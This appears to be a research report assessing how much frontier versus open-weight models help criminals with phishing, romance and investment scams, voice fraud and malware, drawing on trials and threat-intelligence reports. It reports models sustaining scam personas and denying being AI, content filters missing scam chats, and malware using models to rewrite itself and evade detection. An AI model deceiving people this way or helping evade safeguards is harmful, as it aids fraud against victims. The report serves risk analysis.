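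A side experiment by Heiding and colleagues comes closest to comparing closed and open models directly. Five models each wrote 50 phishing emails to invented people from the same instructions, and two models then judged how suspicious the emails were. GPT-4o, one of the judges, generally flagged fewer emails from better models: 50% of those by GPT-3.5, 22% of those by the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, 14% of its own, 4% of those by OpenAI's o1-preview and 2% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also flagged 11% of a small set of genuine emails, a higher rate than for Claude's phishing emails.

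When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge, all 250 emails failed, whichever model had written them. The quality of the writing mattered only against a weak filter. The study sent participants no emails written by Llama, so how people would have reacted to them is unknown. The researchers had too few participants to compare several models, and chose Claude after judging the candidate models' emails themselves.

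### Is phishing saturated?

A frontier model appears to add little to generic phishing emails, such as a password-reset notice sent unchanged to thousands of people. At the German university, GPT-4o and a human-written template drew almost the same number of clicks.

Criminals' behaviour is consistent with this. SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* (2026) reports that Hoxhunt found signs of AI in less than 5% of phishing attempts during the first eleven months of 2025, 56% in December and 40% in January 2026. If poor prose had been losing phishers many victims, they would probably have adopted free models much sooner. However, the count relies on traces such as descriptive comments in an email's code, so it misses AI emails without them.

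In the trial of personalised emails with 101 volunteers, human reviewers changed the text of 48% of the emails they checked, mostly by a word or a few words. The click rate was only two percentage points higher than without human review, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recipients who explained their doubts most often mentioned the sender, and better writing doesn't change whether they recognise the address.

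For some criminals, moderate quality is also enough because they need only one victim. Suppose an intruder emails 30 employees of a company, and each decides independently whether to click. At the 4% click rate of generic emails, the chance that at least one employee clicks is 71%. It rises to 96% at the 10% rate of emails from small open models. Matching a human expert's 24% rate brings it to almost 100%, a gain of only about four points. In practice, an employee who reports the email can protect the rest, so a more convincing email helps the intruder more than this calculation implies.

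An attacker who earns money from each victim gains from every extra click, and the German trial suggests that better models could get more clicks. The human researcher achieved a click rate of 24%, compared with 10% for the models, using the same kind of public information. Czybik and colleagues consider the quality of the profiles the main weakness of their system. In a small trial with people who had agreed to take part, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models.

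One result supports their diagnosis. Employees with the most public information about them clicked least, at 6.3%, compared with 12.7% for those with little and 12.1% for those with a moderate amount. When the small models had many facts, they paraphrased more, kept fewer details and drifted off the subject. A stronger model might handle a long profile better. If it had raised the click rate of the best-documented third of the staff to that of the others, the overall rate would have risen by about two percentage points. These employees may also be warier, although they were not significantly less likely than the others to click on generic emails.

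A better model could also help phishers handle replies. All these trials measured the response to a single email, but a phisher who wants an invoice paid may have to answer questions about it. Judgement and consistency matter more as an exchange goes on, and most in the long conversations of romance and investment scams.

The lead may also help phishers more when they target speakers of less common languages, for whom clumsy wording has long been a warning sign. Models have less text to learn from in these languages, and small open models probably write worse Icelandic or Lao than the largest closed ones. The trials here used English and German, so this remains a guess.

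None of this evidence shows that frontier models have an advantage over today's best open-weight models. The German trial shows room for improvement over small models from around the end of 2024. Larger open models have probably made much of that improvement already, since GPT-4o found accurate and sufficient information on 88% of targets in the other trial, though it had each person's affiliation and field beforehand.

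### What a better email is worth

The expected-return test requires a price for each click. Heiding and colleagues built a simple model of a phisher's income from three factors:

income per email = click rate × chance that a click pays × average take

The researchers used an industry estimate of $136 for the average amount taken per victim. They found no credible figure for how often a click on a phishing link leads to a payment, so they used one from legitimate online marketing, where a median of 2.35% of visits end in a sale. With these numbers, 1,000 automated emails produce 538 clicks, about 13 paying victims and roughly $1,700.

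Experts would earn about the same from 1,000 emails, because their click rate was the same. But at half an hour per email they would need 500 hours, while the automated system needs a minute of human time per email, or about 17 hours. For a phisher whose time is worth the global average wage, profit per hour rises from $1.20 to $98. The researchers estimate that building the system takes about $16,000 of skilled labour, so it pays off only after about 10,000 targets.

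Nearly all of this gain comes from saving time, and an open-weight model saves just as much. The closed models in the volunteer trial cost about four cents per email. The open models in the German trial took about 45 seconds per email and cost less than three cents, including web searches and an assumed rental price for the graphics card. A phisher who switches from handwritten emails to either system gets most of the benefit.

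If each victim yields $136 and 2.35% of clicks produce a victim, raising the click rate by one percentage point brings in an extra 3.2 cents per email. If a frontier model cost two cents more per email than an open one, an increase of less than one point would cover the difference. A large phishing operation could therefore profit from even a small increase, provided it could keep using the frontier model without being banned. The trials are far too small to detect an increase of that size, so they can't rule it out.

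The result depends heavily on the share of clicks that lead to a payment. If that share were a tenth as large, the better model would need to raise the click rate by more than six percentage points to cover the same two cents.

### From a click to a loss

None of the trials measured losses. The link led to a survey in the volunteer trial and to a training page at the German university. On a real phishing site, some people who clicked would have gone no further, and others might have entered a password that was useless to the thief.

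Filters stop some emails before anyone can click. The German researchers had the university's spam filter let their emails through, so their click rates apply to emails that reached the inbox. When they separately ran the emails through the university's security systems, the systems flagged only 1 of 3,949, which suggests that the text alone rarely reveals an attack. A real campaign gives filters other signs to detect, such as many emails from one new domain.

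Language models may also improve the filters. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised about 97% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the genuine ones. But the test included only 18 genuine emails, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in ten, which would be too high for an office. Screening cost $3 to $9 per thousand emails, depending on the model, which a company could pay more easily than it could retrain its staff.

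Multifactor authentication can make a stolen password useless by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Microsoft states in its 2025 report that modern versions cut the risk of a compromised account by more than 99%. That figure can't be applied directly to phishing, because more than 97% of the identity attacks Microsoft recorded were attempts to guess passwords. Services like Tycoon2FA can intercept some second factors along with the password.

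Passkeys and similar methods are stronger because they work only on the genuine website, so a victim cannot give them away on a fake copy. Microsoft (2026) counts them among the best safeguards against cyberattacks. Even if a frontier model writes a more persuasive email and more people click, the phisher gets no usable password for an account protected this way.

Passkeys do not stop an employee from paying a false invoice emailed in a supplier's name. The email may contain no link, so click rates cannot measure its success. The fraud depends on whether the victim still believes the story after asking a question or two.

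## Fraud by conversation: romance scams, investment scams and phone calls

The quality of the conversation should matter far more in a romance or investment scam than in phishing, because the criminal talks to the victim for weeks before asking for money, while a phisher who sends a false invoice may only have to answer a question or two. In a small trial, closed models from 2024 and early 2025 could already hold such long conversations, and open-weight models have since caught up with those models on general tests. Larger models are somewhat more persuasive about politics, but none of the trials described here measured whether a frontier model gets more money out of people than a current open-weight model.

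### How a long scam divides its labour

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studies romance-baiting, in which scammers build an intimate friendship by text and then lead the victim to a fake cryptocurrency investment. It draws on interviews between 2022 and 2025 with five victims and 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

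These operations work from compounds, where gangs hold many workers through debt and threats of violence. Researchers have identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. One compound can house several "companies", each with its own training, scripts and quotas.

| Part of the scam | What happens | Mostly conversation? | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Workers message many strangers, ask about jobs and family, and drop poor prospects | yes | low-level workers |
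| Weeks of chat | Workers write to the victim daily under an invented identity until the victim trusts them | yes | low-level workers |
| Request for money | The victim joins a fake platform, sees false gains and comes under pressure to invest more | partly | senior staff |
| Moving the money | The gang passes the money through a chain of transactions | no | senior staff and launderers |

In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and chatted with them. The other 13% asked for the money, laundered it, or worked in technology and management. Gressel and colleagues conclude that 87% of the labour could be automated. That figure is a share of staff, so it doesn't measure hours or costs, and other divisions may differ.

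From late 2024, the interviews also covered AI. All 34 insiders interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies from the chat history. A person still copied each message into the chat. Some operations were testing ways for one worker to handle several victims at once, but no insider described a model running the weeks of chat on its own.

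The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying a developer for access to a model. Such an operation would gain more from a cheaper model than from a more capable one. This favours open-weight models, at least if the price differences AISI found on hacking tasks also apply to chat.

### A week with an AI partner

Gressel and colleagues ran a blinded trial with 22 people, mostly from a university community, to test whether a model could do the weeks of chat. Participants believed they were getting to know two people over WhatsApp, but one was an AI agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages, while GPT-4o summarised earlier chats and replaced it during outages. The human and the agent both followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks.

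On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of the participants (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). With so few people, the true rates could plausibly be from 27% to 65% for the agent and from 7% to 39% for the human partners. Participants also reported trusting the agent more and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages.

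The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their regular work. Real scammers have months of practice and face punishment if they miss a quota. The agent recommended a productivity app, while the human partners recommended a puzzle game, and neither asked for money. Participants had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial didn't test whether an agent can keep a stranger interested. The trial is good evidence that these models could keep up a false identity for a week, but weak evidence that they could outperform experienced scammers.

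The agent recovered from some mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself a second time, by apologizing for being forgetful. A more capable model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but that would help a scammer little if victims forgive them anyway.

Models that run on a home computer lag the frontier by about a year, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now almost two years old, so a scammer could probably match the agent today without a frontier model or a rented server. However, general benchmarks don't measure warmth or the ability to stay in character for a week.

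Safeguards also did little to stop closed models from being used this way. While GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 were playing the scam persona, the researchers asked them a total of 300 times whether they were AI and never got an admission. They then ran 250 synthetic romance-baiting conversations through three content filters, which correctly identified none of them. Friendly chat with a lonely person looks much the same whether or not a theft follows. Tax scams contain explicit threats, and one of the filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 98% of a set of them.

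### What faster chat would gain

The 87% estimate can stand in for s, the share of labour done with a model, in the formula for overall speed. Suppose a model lets the same staff hold ten times as many conversations. The operation as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.13 + 0.87/10) ≈ 4.6

Even if the chat took no labour, the gain would be at most a factor of 1/0.13, or about 7.7. These gains are large, but they come from replacing human typists, which an open-weight model can do if it chats well enough.

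After a tenfold improvement in chat productivity, chat makes up only about 40% of the remaining labour. If a frontier model then doubled productivity at chat, the whole operation would speed up by a factor of 1/(0.6 + 0.4/2) = 1.25, a gain of 25%. This is probably an overestimate, because open-weight and frontier models both write faster than victims reply. The frontier model would save labour only if it needed less correction or supervision.

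The calculation also assumes that the other 13% of the staff can keep up. In a division of 300, that is about 39 people, and only some of them persuade victims to invest. Insiders consistently said that syndicates reserve this step for their most skilled people, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. A frontier model would be worth much more if it could take over the request for money and an open-weight model could not. None of the insiders described an operation that had tried giving this step to a model.

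### Does persuasion grow with capability?

The largest trials of AI persuasion are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The trials separated several possible sources of persuasive power.

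| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Open-weight Llama models with a second model choosing the most persuasive of several drafts | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
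| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The average shift in opinion across all tests was 9.4 points, and a tenfold increase in computing power added about a sixth of that. The effect of size was clearest among open-weight models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Size had no reliable effect among models that their developers had trained further. The newer version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok 3 (9.1), which are probably much larger.

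The most relevant result for a criminal with an open-weight model concerns Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9 when the second model chose its replies, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. However, the second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations with known results. Few criminals have data like that, although a large scam operation learns which of its conversations end in a payment.

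In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven closed models from 2025 and concluded that recent gains in general capability had made models substantially more persuasive. In their first experiment, conversations with four of these models raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a campaign video. An earlier study with Claude 3.5 had found no significant difference between AI and campaign material.

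Their ranking of individual models fits this conclusion less well. Claude Sonnet 4 raised support by 22 points and Grok 4 by 19, although Grok 4's developer had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a difficult expert exam. Newer models may well be more persuasive as a group, but a model's rank on a general benchmark is a poor predictor of how persuasive it is. A lead of a few months in general capability may therefore make a model only slightly more persuasive, or no more persuasive at all.

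### Why long messages are less useful to a scammer

Newer models can also be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared frontier models with several groups of people, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The models shifted political opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Individual coaching narrowed but did not close the gap.

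Much of the models' advantage came from writing more. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Models limited to roughly the debaters' message length and speed did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims per conversation, accurate or not, predicted most of the differences in persuasion.

A scammer who poses as a lover can't make much use of this advantage, because someone who answers every message within a second with 300 words of facts doesn't seem human. The agent in the romance-baiting trial wrote 10 to 30 words at a time and waited before replying. A fake investment adviser can give longer explanations, so fluent argument may help more in that role.

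### From opinions to payments

A scammer needs the victim to act, and the models that change opinions most are not necessarily the best at getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with frontier models led people to sign real petitions and give money to the organisations behind them. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But across the combinations of model and approach in the first experiment, the effect on opinions showed no sign of correlating with the effect on signing.

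The choice of persuasion strategy also mattered less for actions than for opinions. Eight strategies raised signing by 16 to 24 points, and the one built on facts about the issue did worst, although it was among the best at changing opinions. The researchers suggest that the main difficulty may be getting people to engage at all. Scam compounds have the same problem, which is why they message so many strangers.

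Models can also persuade people to give away small sums. In the comparison with human experts, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an investment scam. Some of its 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India were told that they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one of the two. A comparison group read cards that made a similarly one-sided case.

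People who talked to the model were more likely to change their minds in its favour and to stake a small real bonus on the investment plan they had chosen. Explicitly telling the model to use manipulative tactics did not significantly increase the share who staked money. In a parallel test about food supplements, the model did not get significantly more people to commit money than the cards did. The study tested only one model, so it doesn't show whether a more capable one would do better.

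Persuasion also has to last longer in politics than in fraud. The opinion shifts in the trial with debaters had mostly faded 5 to 10 months later, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. Such fading is a problem for a campaign that wants votes months later, but less so for a fraudster, who needs the victim to believe the story only until the money has gone.

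Fraudsters can also choose their targets. A political campaign needs to move many ordinary voters a little, while a scam compound drops everyone who is poor, slow to reply or suspicious and spends its time on the few who remain. Those few may trust a mediocre model as readily as an excellent one, and average effects on survey participants are weak evidence of how they would respond. But victims of investment scams may lose their savings, and models could differ in how well they persuade people to risk that much, even if they don't differ when only a £1 bonus is at stake.

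### Cloned voices and live calls

A phone scam requires a model that can listen and speak. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) describes an early test in which voice agents built on GPT-4o attempted five common scams, five times each, on a researcher playing a gullible victim. The agents succeeded in 36% of attempts, ranging from 20% for a bank transfer to 60% for stealing a Gmail login. A successful scam cost less than 75 cents on average.

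In several of the scams, most failures happened because the agent misheard a username or password. The bank transfer took 26 actions, and the agent mainly had trouble with the bank's website. Models have become much better at operating websites since 2024, so these rates are out of date. The test also left out the hardest part of a real call, convincing someone who has doubts.

The quality of cloned voices seems to have little room left to improve. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a cloned voice for the real person about 80% of the time. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that AI voices do not seem even more human than real ones, though fraud only requires them to seem equally human.

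*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham et al., 2026) used actual scam scripts to test whether people can tell AI voices from human ones. The 22 listeners heard 16 short clips, half of them with AI voices, and classified only 37.5% correctly, worse than guessing. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The study used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so the exact figure means little, but the results give no sign that people can hear the difference.

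*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these voice studies, with 4,100 adults in the United States. Participants heard a recording or read a transcript of a scam call and said whether they would comply. Across all the scams, 16.5% answered yes or were unsure. The highest rate, 36%, was for a call in the cloned voice of a sister in distress.

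Compliance depended heavily on the caller's story. The odds of compliance were about three times as high for a request for donations as for a call about a MasterCard account, and more than five times as high for the sister in distress. The caller's perceived persuasiveness predicted compliance better than how human the voice sounded. The participants were judging recordings and had nothing to lose, so the rates don't predict how many people would pay during a real call.

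The same study estimated the hourly profit from each caller. Human callers paid US wages would lose $27 an hour. Systems using voices from ElevenLabs, Sesame and Google's Gemini would make $1 to $3, while those using voices from OpenAI, Meta and Play.AI would lose money. Building a system would cost about $16,000, so even the most profitable one would have to make calls day and night for 226 days to recover the cost. Automation would save scam compounds less, because they pay their workers far less than US wages.

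Two of the three profitable options came from companies that specialise in speech, and OpenAI, a frontier developer, was among the unprofitable ones. For now, a scammer doesn't need a frontier lab to get a convincing voice, and can separately choose the language model that generates the words.

A frontier model is probably less valuable on live calls because replies must be fast. Someone texting may wait minutes for a reply without suspicion, but a silence of several seconds on the phone is awkward. A model that reasons at length before answering would have to skip much of that reasoning, so a smaller, faster model might do almost as well. The studies that used recordings could not test this.

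Some evidence suggests that voice agents could still become more persuasive. AI Directory describes a working paper on calls to people with overdue loans. The AI callers understood speech and answered questions but were substantially less effective than humans at getting people to pay. If more capable models closed this gap, the lead could matter for phone fraud. But the comparison with fraud is loose, because debt collectors have to follow rules that scammers ignore.

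### What the official loss figures show

People in the United States told the FBI they lost $20.9 billion to online crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion. Reported losses were $8.6 billion from investment scams, $2.1 billion from fake technical and customer support, $929 million from romance scams and $798 million from impersonation of government officials. Romance-baiting combines romance and investment scams, so the romance figure alone probably understates it.

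For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million (PPC Land). That is about 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million (iTnews, *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*), or about 7% of all investment scam losses.

The FBI has good reason to say that the true numbers could be higher, because victims can report AI only if they noticed it. In the week-long trial, nearly all the participants who became suspicious of their AI partner decided that it was human after all. Some complaints may also be wrongly counted as involving AI, for example if a fake investment only claimed to use AI for trading.

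Complaints that mentioned AI involved an average loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. This doesn't show that AI doubles what a scammer can take, because investment scams, which tend to involve large losses, made up 71% of AI-related losses but only 41% of losses overall.

ASIS puts EU fraud losses in 2025 at $64.1 billion, more than three times the FBI's fraud figure. The difference may come from the method of counting, because the FBI's total covers only losses reported to one office. Neither figure shows which models scammers used or how much they would have stolen without them. Losses could also rise because criminals contacted more people, moved into new countries or found easier ways to receive money.

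### Getting the money out

As with phishing emails, even a slight gain in persuasion could cover the cost of a better model. The FBI received 72,984 complaints about investment scams, with an average loss of about $118,000. If a frontier model turned one more conversation in every thousand into a loss of that size, the scammer would take an average of $118 more per conversation, probably much more than the model would cost. People with large losses may be more likely to complain, so the typical loss is probably smaller, but even a tenth of that gain would probably exceed the model's cost.

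A scammer's income can be less than the victim's loss, though. To receive a bank transfer, a scammer needs an account that investigators can't trace to them. Scammers often use money mules, people who let stolen money pass through their accounts, sometimes for a fee and sometimes without understanding what they are doing. Banks freeze these accounts when they notice them, so scammers have to keep finding new ones. Banks may also delay an unusual payment, check the name on the receiving account, or call the customer.

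These obstacles reduce the gain from better conversation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose victims try to send a gang 100 payments of $10,000 a month. Banks stop 40 of them, and mules and launderers keep 30% of the rest, so the gang receives $420,000 of the $1 million. A model that persuades 10% more victims raises attempted payments by $100,000 but the gang's income by only $42,000. If the gang's mule accounts can handle only 60 payments a month, its income doesn't rise at all until it finds more accounts.

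Better conversation can weaken one of these obstacles, the bank's questions. Some scammers coach their victims on how to answer them, and a more persuasive model might get more payments through. It would not help with a frozen account or a launderer's fee.

Cryptocurrency avoids some of the checks because the gang needs no bank account to receive it. But the victim usually still has to buy it with money from a bank, and the gang has to exchange it for money it can spend. Large syndicates can do this with very large sums. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. Cashing out therefore limits a small gang with a few mule accounts more than a syndicate with its own launderers, so the syndicate is better placed to profit from a more persuasive model.

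## Writing malware

Most malware is ordinary software put to criminal use, and open-weight models can already write much of it. When investigators have identified the model behind AI-assisted malware, it has usually been an open-weight model or a small, cheap closed one. A frontier model probably helps more with large programs and frequent rewriting, but nobody has measured how much criminals gain from that help.

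### What malware authors need

A malware author needs working code, a way to get it onto victims' machines, a way to evade security software, and servers to control it. Writing the code is mostly ordinary programming. Simple ransomware searches folders, encrypts files and sends them to a server, as backup software does, so a model that can write a backup program has most of the coding skill required.

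The servers need some programming too, such as a web page that lists infected machines. But the author also has to pay for the servers anonymously and replace them when hosting companies shut them down. Delivery usually means deceiving someone or exploiting a flaw in the victim's software. Avoiding detection is a continuing contest with security companies, which look for both known malware and suspicious behaviour.

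Many criminals rent malware instead of writing it, as ransomware affiliates do. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) reports that LockBit, one of the groups that supply affiliates, accounted for 44% of ransomware incidents worldwide in 2022. A newer example is TELEPUZ, a modular program offered as a service, which Elastic Security Labs analyzed in 2026.

The rental price limits what a better model is worth to someone who only wants to use malware. If a suitable program rents for $200 a month (an invented price), a model that can write an equally good one saves at most $200 a month, minus the cost of the model and the time spent testing. The model could be worth more to a seller, who earns from every customer, or to a criminal who needs something that nobody rents out. A private program may also go undetected for longer, because security companies encounter a popular rented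 program in many attacks and learn to recognise it.

### Malware that consults a model while it runs

In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock. Two days later it learned that PromptLock was a university prototype, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*.

Raz and colleagues built it to test whether a language model could run a ransomware attack without a human operator. They set up a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, and hid ten sensitive files among several hundred harmless ones on each. Their program then prompted a model to write the code for each step, from listing the files to attacking them, and finally to write the ransom note. They tested two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The smaller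 one is about a 14 GB download and can run on a good home computer.

| Step | 20 billion parameters | 120 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files recognised | 63% | 69% |
| Recognised files successfully attacked | 90% | 96% |
| Runs in which the model extracted the files' contents | 93% | 23% |

The larger model was about six percentage points better than the smaller one at recognising and attacking files, but far worse at extracting their contents because it often refused. A criminal could retrain it to stop refusing, and would then have a model slightly better than the smaller one.

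The experiment left out much of what makes ransomware difficult. The researchers assumed their program was already on the victim's machine, and they did not try to evade security software, spread through a network or negotiate a payment. They also gave the models an outline of the encryption routine. Within those limits, small open-weight models from 2025 could write the working parts of simple ransomware.

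LameHug, by contrast, was part of a real espionage operation. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), from Ukraine's computer emergency response team (CERT-UA), describes emails to Ukrainian government bodies that appeared to come from a ministry official. The attached program collected information about the machine, searched for documents and sent them to the attackers. CERT-UA attributes the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services.

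Google Threat Intelligence Group found that malware it calls PROMPTSTEAL used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The malware sent its requests to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, probably with stolen access credentials. Google had not seen malware query a language model in a live operation before.

The LameHug malware used a model to turn fixed descriptions into short commands that a competent programmer could have written in advance, so a frontier model would have had little room to do better. The design also made the malware dependent on the company hosting the model, which could cut off its access.

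### Malware that a model wrote in advance

A malware author can also use a model as other programmers do, and release only the finished code. The most advanced documented example is VoidLink, a set of tools for controlling Linux servers, particularly those in the cloud, after a break-in. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concludes that AI wrote almost all of it, probably under the direction of one person.

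VoidLink's developer left plans and source code exposed on a server, so Check Point could reconstruct how it was built. Development began in late November 2025 with TRAE, a commercial AI coding tool. By 4 December, about a week later, VoidLink worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. Check Point does not name the model that wrote the code.

AI probably saved a great deal of time, but the plans cannot be used to measure how much. They described more than 30 weeks of work by three teams, which might suggest that AI made the work thirty times as fast, but a model wrote the plans and the teams apparently never existed. The developer had also given the model a small existing program to start from.

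In its first analysis of VoidLink, Check Point Research found that the developer had a high level of expertise, including detailed knowledge of operating systems. It linked the project to Chinese-affiliated developers, although their exact affiliation is unclear. It thought they intended VoidLink for commercial purposes, so the malware was probably a product for sale.

The malware behind a bank fraud in Mexico was much cruder, and it had real victims. Elastic Security Labs discovered the operation in June 2026 and traced parts of its software to October 2025. Fake security checks tricked people into installing a set of scripts, which Elastic named SCMBANKER. The scripts alerted an operator when a victim opened a bank's website. The operator could then display a false warning, persuade the victim to call, or divert a payment.

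Elastic found signs that a model had written most of the scripts in response to requests in Spanish, and that the operator had used its output with little review. Elastic could not identify the model. The criminals had secured their servers so badly that anyone could download the scripts and change the list of targets without a password. They used a commercial remote-access program to take full control of a victim's machine, rather than writing their own.

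This operation depended more on deception and human attention than on good code. The operator watched a live list of victims and chose the most promising. With a more capable model, the operator might have noticed the open servers and kept the operation hidden for longer, but the crude version was already good enough to attack people.

### What Google found

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five malware programs that used AI in new ways. It had seen three of them in real operations, including LameHug and a program that used AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to search for secrets. The other two, PromptLock and PROMPTFLUX, were experimental. PROMPTFLUX was meant to have Google's Gemini rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it, but it was unfinished and could not compromise a machine. Google disabled the accounts behind it.

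Three months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that AI had not given state hackers breakthrough capabilities, and that criminals had made no breakthroughs in developing AI tools. A new program called HONESTCUE also used Gemini to write part of its code. Google thought one person or a small group had made it, and that it was still a proof of concept.

By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had found that AI was speeding up the development of malware that changes its form, though it described many of these efforts as experimental. Attackers linked to Russia had used two programs with AI-written filler code against Ukrainian organisations. Google also examined PROMPTSPY, an Android program that used Gemini to operate an infected phone. It found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official store, and Android's built-in protection blocked the known versions, though a new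 version might get through.

Google's later reports focused more on automated attacks. In September, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) described criminals and state hackers using AI to automate and scale up their work. In November, Google reported an agent that exploited known software flaws without human input, which is a different task from writing malware.

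| Malware | Type of case | Model | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptLock | University experiment | gpt-oss (open) | Wrote code during the attack |
| LameHug | State operation | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (open) | Wrote commands during the attack |
| PROMPTFLUX | Unfinished, probably criminal | Gemini 1.5 Flash (closed) | Was meant to rewrite the malware |
| PROMPTSPY | Android malware, author unknown | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (closed) | Operated the phone |
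| VoidLink | Probably a product for sale | Unknown | Wrote most of the code in advance |
| SCMBANKER | Bank fraud with real victims | Unknown | Wrote most of the code in advance |

Both Gemini models in the table are small, fast versions, and Google already had stronger ones when it reported the malware. The malware's developers could probably have switched to a stronger Gemini with little effort. They didn't, which suggests that model ability was not their main concern, at least for the short tasks that malware sends to a model while running. The table gives much less information about large programs, because the models behind VoidLink and SCMBANKER are unknown.

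Using a closed model can also expose a malware author. An Iranian state group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, this helped Google disrupt the Iranian group's operations more broadly.

The known cases probably overrepresent careless malware developers. Elastic recognised the AI-written scripts by traces left in the code, and Check Point learned how VoidLink was made only because its developer exposed the files. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI's role is often invisible in the finished program. In a survey of criminal forums, Check Point Research (2026) found mostly unsophisticated uses of AI, but noted that more capable people leave fewer traces there. Some of them may be using frontier models to write better malware without anyone noticing.

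Counts of malware do not settle whether the frontier lead matters either. Security Today's *AI is Supercharging Old-School Cybercriminal Tactics* (2025) reports Elastic's finding that generic threats rose by 15.5% in a year. Elastic says these threats are typically AI-built loaders, small programs that install other malware, but the figure covers the whole category, not just AI-written programs. Even if AI caused the entire rise, the models used date from 2025 or earlier, and the best open-weight models have since matched them on general tests.

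### How much coding ability is enough?

Two of CAISI's tests measure programming. In SWE-Bench Verified, the model has to fix 489 problems from 12 popular software projects by changing the existing code. In PortBench, it has to rebuild a whole program in another language, and its score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes.

| Model | Weights | SWE-Bench Verified | PortBench |
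|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | open | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 74% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 81% | 78% |
| Mythos Preview | closed, restricted | 90% | 80% |

The lead of GPT-5.5, a closed model, over GLM-5.2, an open one, is clearly wider on PortBench, the test with larger tasks. It is 36 points there and 6 on SWE-Bench Verified. It is less clear that the gap widens for Opus 4.8, another closed model. Its lead grows from 12 points to 19, but if the scores are treated as chances of success, its odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. The lead in points is larger on PortBench mainly because the scores are closer to the middle of the scale.

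Some of the difference may also arise because SWE-Bench Verified is public and PortBench is not. The results are from July 2026, and newer open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have come out since.

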